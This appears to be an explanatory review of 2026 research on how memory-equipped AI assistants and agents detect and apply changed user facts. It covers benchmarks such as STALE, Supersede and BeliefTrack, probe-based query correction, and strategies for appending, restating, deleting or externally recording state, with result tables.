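*STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark for how assistants that remember a user over months handle changes the user implies but doesn't announce. In one example, a user says they cycle to work every day and, months later, mentions having broken a leg playing basketball. An assistant might correctly answer no when asked whether the user still cycles to work, but suggest a cycling route when given the same history and asked only for the week's commute plan. The first answer shows that the assistant can work out the current situation, but it still follows the old routine when the request for a plan doesn't mention the leg.

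STALE contains 400 scenarios, in histories of up to 150,000 tokens. In some, both statements concern the same attribute, as when a user who lives in Seattle later sets up utilities for a new apartment in Portland. In others, like the one about the broken leg, a change in one thing undermines an assumption about another. Each scenario comes with three kinds of question:

- A direct question asks whether the old fact still holds.
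- A false-premise question assumes that it does, for instance by asking for a bike maintenance plan on the grounds that the user rides daily.
- A neutral request, such as the one for a commute plan, mentions neither the old fact nor the change.

The table shows the percentage of acceptable answers for four of the models.

| Model | Overall | Direct: same attribute | Direct: related attribute | False premise: same attribute | False premise: related attribute | Neutral: same attribute | Neutral: related attribute |
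|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55.2 | 92.0 | 69.0 | 30.0 | 14.0 | 71.0 | 55.0 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 31.3 | 76.0 | 42.0 | 4.0 | 3.5 | 39.0 | 23.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 15.7 | 35.0 | 9.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 29.0 | 17.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 2.6 | 6.5 | 6.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 3.0 | 0.0 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 55.2%, the highest of any model without an added memory system. There appear to be no published scores for newer models without one.

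Every scenario includes all three questions, so subtracting the neutral-request score from the direct-question score gives the minimum share of scenarios in which a model correctly reported a change when asked but didn't apply it. Qwen3.5-27B passed the direct question in 76% of the same-attribute scenarios and the neutral request in 39%, so this happened in at least 37% of them.

The false-premise scores are harder to interpret. The question's claim that the user rides every day is also the latest statement on the subject, so a model might reasonably infer that the leg has healed. Some of the related-attribute scenarios also require a doubtful inference. In one, a user who had settled into life in Portland later finds a bark scorpion in their boot during relentless dry heat. The model is expected to conclude that the user no longer lives in Portland, but the user could be on holiday. A low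 score can therefore mean that the model didn't infer the change, rather than that it noticed the change and still relied on the old fact.

Chao and colleagues also measured attention in two Qwen3.5 models. The models attended clearly from the question to both the old and the new conversation, but only weakly from the new conversation to the old one. This fits the earlier evidence that models keep both values and select one when asked a question. On neutral requests, correct answers tended to come with relatively more attention to the new conversation, though this doesn't show that the attention caused them.

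### Losing the new fact from the agent's notes

When a history grows too long to include in every prompt, an agent can keep notes and discard the original text. It then has to preserve the current value of a fact each time it rewrites the notes. *Supersede* (Patel, 2026) separates failures to maintain this memory from failures to understand an update. It uses 78 questions about changed facts from LongMemEval, a benchmark of long conversations. In one condition, the model reads all the relevant conversations at once. In the other, it reads them one at a time, keeps at most 300 characters of notes, and answers from the notes alone.

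| Model | Full conversations | Notes only |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 82% | 63% |
| GPT-4.1 | 91% | 64% |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 77% |

GPT-5.4 answered 13 questions correctly from the full text but not from its notes, and only one the other way round, so its difficulty was mostly with the notes rather than with understanding the updates.

Much of that difficulty may be ordinary forgetting. GPT-5.4 said it had no information about Rachel when asked where she had moved, which is a different error from naming her old home. Questions about facts that never changed would show how much of the gap comes from updates, but Patel doesn't report any.

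On 25 questions, GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy with notes fell from 68% to 28% when the history grew from about 2 conversations to 48. Accuracy was still 28% with a character limit 24 times as high. The added conversations were distractions, not further updates, so this result concerns memory in general as well as outdated facts.

Patel then trained Qwen2.5-3B with reinforcement learning on 2,000 invented histories, rewarding it for answering with the current value. On the real conversations, its score rose from 7 to 13 correct answers out of 78 (9.0% to 16.7%). This is a small gain from a single run. The training environment can also penalise old values, but this run didn't use the penalty, so the model may have learned to keep more facts in its notes rather than specifically to replace outdated ones.

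Commercial assistants face the same problem. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, which announces a new memory system for ChatGPT, lists staleness among the problems that prompted the system. According to Patel, OpenAI reports that the system successfully updates outdated context 75.1% of the time, compared with 9.4% in 2024, but hasn't released the test.

### When to update, keep or ignore

An agent is also unreliable if it revises its conclusions too readily. *When Should Models Change Their Minds?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduces BeliefTrack, which tests for both problems. In one of its two tasks, the model starts with a list of possible rules about triples of numbers. It is told whether particular triples fit the hidden rule, and after each one it must list every rule that is still possible. The other task has the same structure, but the model lists possible faults in an electrical circuit and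 the evidence is instrument readings. A program computes the correct list at every step.

The benchmark counts it as a failure if the model changes a correct list when new evidence is redundant, doesn't revise its list when a correction replaces earlier evidence, or changes its answer because of irrelevant text such as an appeal to authority. A correction can make a previously excluded rule possible again, so the model has to undo an inference as well as replace a fact.

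The table shows failure rates for Qwen3.5-9B. The last row is for a version trained with reinforcement learning on the rule task alone.

| Version | Rules: keep | Rules: update | Rules: ignore | Circuits: keep | Circuits: update | Circuits: ignore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 47.0% | 60.0% | 83.7% | 43.2% | 62.7% | 95.4% |
| Told how to track evidence | 49.0% | 69.0% | 81.4% | 47.4% | 63.5% | 81.4% |
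| Trained on rules | 6.0% | 8.0% | 18.6% | 20.0% | 21.4% | 34.9% |

These rates are high partly because a case counts as a failure if any of three attempts fails. If attempts fail independently, a 60% rate corresponds to about 26% per attempt. The model also failed 47% of the rule cases in which nothing should change, so many of its update failures may be general reasoning errors. The scores don't show how many wrong lists matched the old list.

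The training reward measured the overlap between the model's list $\hat S$ and the correct list $S^*$:

$$R = \frac{|\hat S \cap S^*|}{|\hat S \cup S^*|}$$

Across models and tasks, this training reduced failures by an average of 70.9%. It also helped with two things it hadn't covered: the other task and ignoring irrelevant text. Xu and colleagues then took the average difference between the trained and untrained models' hidden states and added it to the untrained model's hidden states, which reduced that model's update failures by 92.3% on one task and 23.5% on the other. The untrained model could evidently do much better without any change to its weights, at least on the first task.

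### Requirements that never reach the action

Dokme and Heck studied why a model that has read a requirement fails to act on it. In their simulated booking conversations, a model often left a requirement out of its database query, for instance by searching for a cheap restaurant without specifying the area the customer wanted. They sorted these omissions with two measurements. A probe at the decision site estimated whether the model represented the slot, such as the area, as active. They then supplied the slot's name and checked whether the model ranked the right value above its strongest competitor.

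| Type of omission | Qwen2.5-7B omissions | Fixed by supplying the slot's name |
|---|---|---|
| The probe doesn't find the slot active | 230 | 47.8% |
| The slot is active, but a competing value wins | 38 | 13.2% |
| The slot is active and the right value isn't beaten, but the query leaves it out | 197 | 93.4% |
| Unclear | 222 | 55.4% |

To test the repair in the last column, the researchers added only the name of the missing slot to the query and let the model write the value. The 93.4% partly reflects the method, because they had sorted the omissions by what the model preferred after seeing that name. The 47.8% is more informative, because the probe suggested that these slots were inactive, yet the model wrote the right value for nearly half of them once it had the name.

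The model chose a competing value in only 38 of the 687 omissions (about 6%), and that value was not necessarily a superseded one. It therefore left out requirements much more often than it chose wrong values for them. Llama-3.1-8B had a similar mix of types, but supplying the name fixed fewer of its omissions.

Dokme and Heck used the probe to build a controller that corrects the model's query before the database receives it. If $p_s$ is the probe's estimated probability that slot $s$ is active, the controller proposes to

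$$\text{add } s \text{ if it is missing and } p_s > 0.70, \qquad \text{delete } s \text{ if it is present and } p_s < 0.50$$

When the controller adds a slot, it uses the latest value the customer explicitly gave. It replaces a value already in the query only if the customer later gave a different one with a recognised phrase for a change. It does not delete a requirement that the customer's words still support. The controller uses the hidden states to find which slots matter and the text to find their values, which fits the earlier result that slots are much easier to read from the decision site than values.

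The researchers compared it with other methods on 1,000 customer goals for each of five models. The table gives averages.

| Method | Task success | Exactly correct queries | Correct drafts left correct | Wrong drafts corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 27.2% | 31.8% | – | – |
| Model restates all requirements first | 32.8% | 35.3% | 50.3% | 20.9% |
| The same, with ten examples | 36.3% | 39.3% | 52.3% | 25.1% |
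| Separate trained tracker | 37.2% | 54.9% | 65.4% | 40.2% |
| Controller | 37.1% | 62.1% | 96.5% | 40.1% |
| Correct requirements supplied | 42.3% | 98.3% | – | – |

The controller nearly doubled the share of correct queries, but task success rose by only about 10 percentage points. Most tasks failed even with the correct requirements supplied, so much of the remaining difficulty lies elsewhere in the conversation. In a separate analysis, the controller restored 83.3% of requirements the model had available but left out, but only 13.1% of those displaced by a competing value, so it mainly fixes omissions. It also depends on a fixed list of slots and on labelled conversations to train the probe, which an agent with more varied work may not have.

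### Appending a correction

The simplest way to update a value is to add the new one to the log and leave the old one in place. Qin and Lu (2026), in *Memory of Memory*, tested how well this works as changes accumulate. They changed an object's location one to eight times, mixed these events with events about four other objects, and asked Qwen3-4B where the object was. A search system gave the model the ten events most similar to the question, so the model didn't see them in chronological order.

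| Changes to the location | Events ranked by similarity | The same, with order numbers | The object's own events in order | Stored current value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 72.9% | 97.9% | 100% | 100% |
| 4 | 42.9% | 80.0% | 98.6% | 100% |
| 8 | 25.0% | 64.3% | 94.3% | 100% |

The search nearly always found the necessary events, and the model did well when it saw only those events in order. Appending therefore failed mainly because the model had to reconstruct their order. An agent that searches its memory should at least keep the order of the entries it retrieves.

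Order numbers work less well when the model has to combine several facts. On a stream of 455 facts with frequent changes, they gave 94% accuracy on questions about one fact and 14% on questions that linked several. A store that had already worked out the current value of each fact scored 95% and 41%. Even after a single correction in the right order, the old value still has some influence on a model's predictions, as Ding found with corrected statements, though usually too little to change the answer.

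### Restating the full current state

An agent can also write out everything that is currently true after each change. The old values stay in the text, but the agent no longer needs to consult them in later steps. Nadgir, Balasubramanian and Chaudhari (2026), in *The Dichotomy Between Pattern Recognition and Step-by-Step Reasoning*, trained Qwen2.5-1.5B to answer questions about stories in which people move objects and miss each other's moves. Accuracy was 86.6% when the model wrote out every object's location and every person's beliefs after each step, but 43.8% when it described only what each step changed, even though the written reasoning was nearly as long.

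The drawback is that a wrong statement can replace a right one. In a similar experiment with equations, models that restated the equation after every operation relied largely on the latest version rather than the earlier text, whether or not it was correct. They tended to carry an error forward into later steps, and when the researchers inserted an equation from a different problem, they usually went on to solve that one.

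Restating also helps models without special training less. When Dokme and Heck asked models to list all current requirements before each query, only about half of the previously correct answers stayed correct. An agent could reduce this risk by checking each restatement against the log or restating less often. Nadgir and colleagues found that restating less often made errors easier to recover from but lowered accuracy.

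### Deleting or rewriting the old entry

If an agent removes the old entry from its memory before the model reads it, the old value is no longer mentioned in the model's input, though other entries may still imply it, such as a saved reminder to service the bike. *Language Modeling with Editable External Knowledge* (Li, Liu et al., 2024) introduced ERASE, a system that checks related entries whenever a new document arrives and keeps them, rewrites them or marks them false. On news articles and conversations that state changes directly, ERASE raised accuracy by 6 to 13 percentage points over a system that only adds entries. It did not clearly improve accuracy when the model had to infer that a change in one fact altered another.

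Replacing old values can be very effective for simple facts. In a test in *TEPA* (2026), 58.3% of answers were correct when the memory only added entries. Keeping just the latest value of each fact raised this to 89.0%, as did TEPA's more elaborate method for withdrawing old entries.

The agent has to carry out the replacement, though. In *StaleBench*, retrieved memory entries contradicted each other 2.7% of the time when GLM-4.6 managed the memory, compared with 65.3% when Qwen2.5-14B did. Qwen2.5-14B, the smaller model, often labelled an entry as updated without changing its text. Qin and Lu found that Mem0, a memory system designed to overwrite old entries, gave the old value for 43.8% to 59.2% of changed facts. In a related test, it had registered only 8.6% of the changes, so these errors are weak evidence about what happens when overwriting succeeds.

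Even when deletion works, it can keep an agent from reversing a mistaken update. Suppose an agent records a client's budget as $30,000, replaces it with $50,000, and then learns that the second figure was wrong. If the message correcting the mistake doesn't repeat the first figure, the agent can recover it only from a record. Qin and Lu's system restored the earlier value in all 140 such cases when it kept replaced values, and in none when it deleted them.

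Answering some questions also requires entries that look outdated. The answer to "How many films have I watched?" depends on every mention of a film, but a program may treat each new film as replacing the last. When Qin and Lu removed apparently superseded passages from the search results, accuracy on such questions fell from 29.3% to 15.2%.

Deletion is also risky when two reports conflict and the later one isn't clearly right. In a *StateFuse* (2026) experiment, agents that kept only the latest report succeeded in 60% of tasks and acted with false confidence in the other 40%. Agents that could see the conflict and check it succeeded in every task.

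### Keeping the state in an outside record

A record outside the model can keep the old value but label it as replaced, so the agent normally gives the model only the current one. Chao and colleagues built such a system, CUPMem, which also looks for older entries that a change affects indirectly. It raised GPT-4o mini's overall score on STALE from 8.7% to 68.0%, above Gemini 3.1 Pro's score without a memory system. Most of that lead came from the false-premise questions. On neutral requests, GPT-4o mini with CUPMem scored 32% and 43% on the two kinds of scenario, compared with Gemini's 71% and 55%. Recording that a fact was outdated therefore didn't ensure that the model used the new one in its plans.

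*TRACE* (2026) later tested CUPMem with a Qwen model on three small groups of the related-attribute scenarios. Overall scores ranged from 70% to 90%, and CUPMem used about two million tokens per group. These scores suggest that CUPMem can work with a different model, but the groups are too small to estimate its performance precisely.

Records work less consistently in other settings. For tracking the state of software, *LatticeMind* (2026) reports a score of 0.83 for an outside record, 0.70 for the best running summary and 0.52 for joining the documents. But on its second software benchmark, the record scored 0.51 and a summary scored 0.61.

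Qin and Lu's system did well when facts arrived in a regular format but had trouble with natural conversation. The small model that maintained the record often missed facts mentioned in passing, such as a runner's new personal best. On 78 questions about changed facts, answering from the record was 52.6% accurate, compared with 69.2% for searching the original conversations. Using the record also produced more outdated answers (33.3% against 23.6%).

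A combination worked better, in which the agent searched the original conversations and removed an older passage only when a retrieved newer one had superseded it. Outdated answers fell to 10.9%, but accuracy also fell slightly, to 65.4%, because the agent sometimes removed a passage it needed.

Agents often get prices, file contents and booking details from tools in a fixed format. Ordinary software could record changes to this data without relying on a model to notice them, and keep the earlier versions for questions about the past. But if someone mentions a broken leg, a model would still have to work out which plans it affects.
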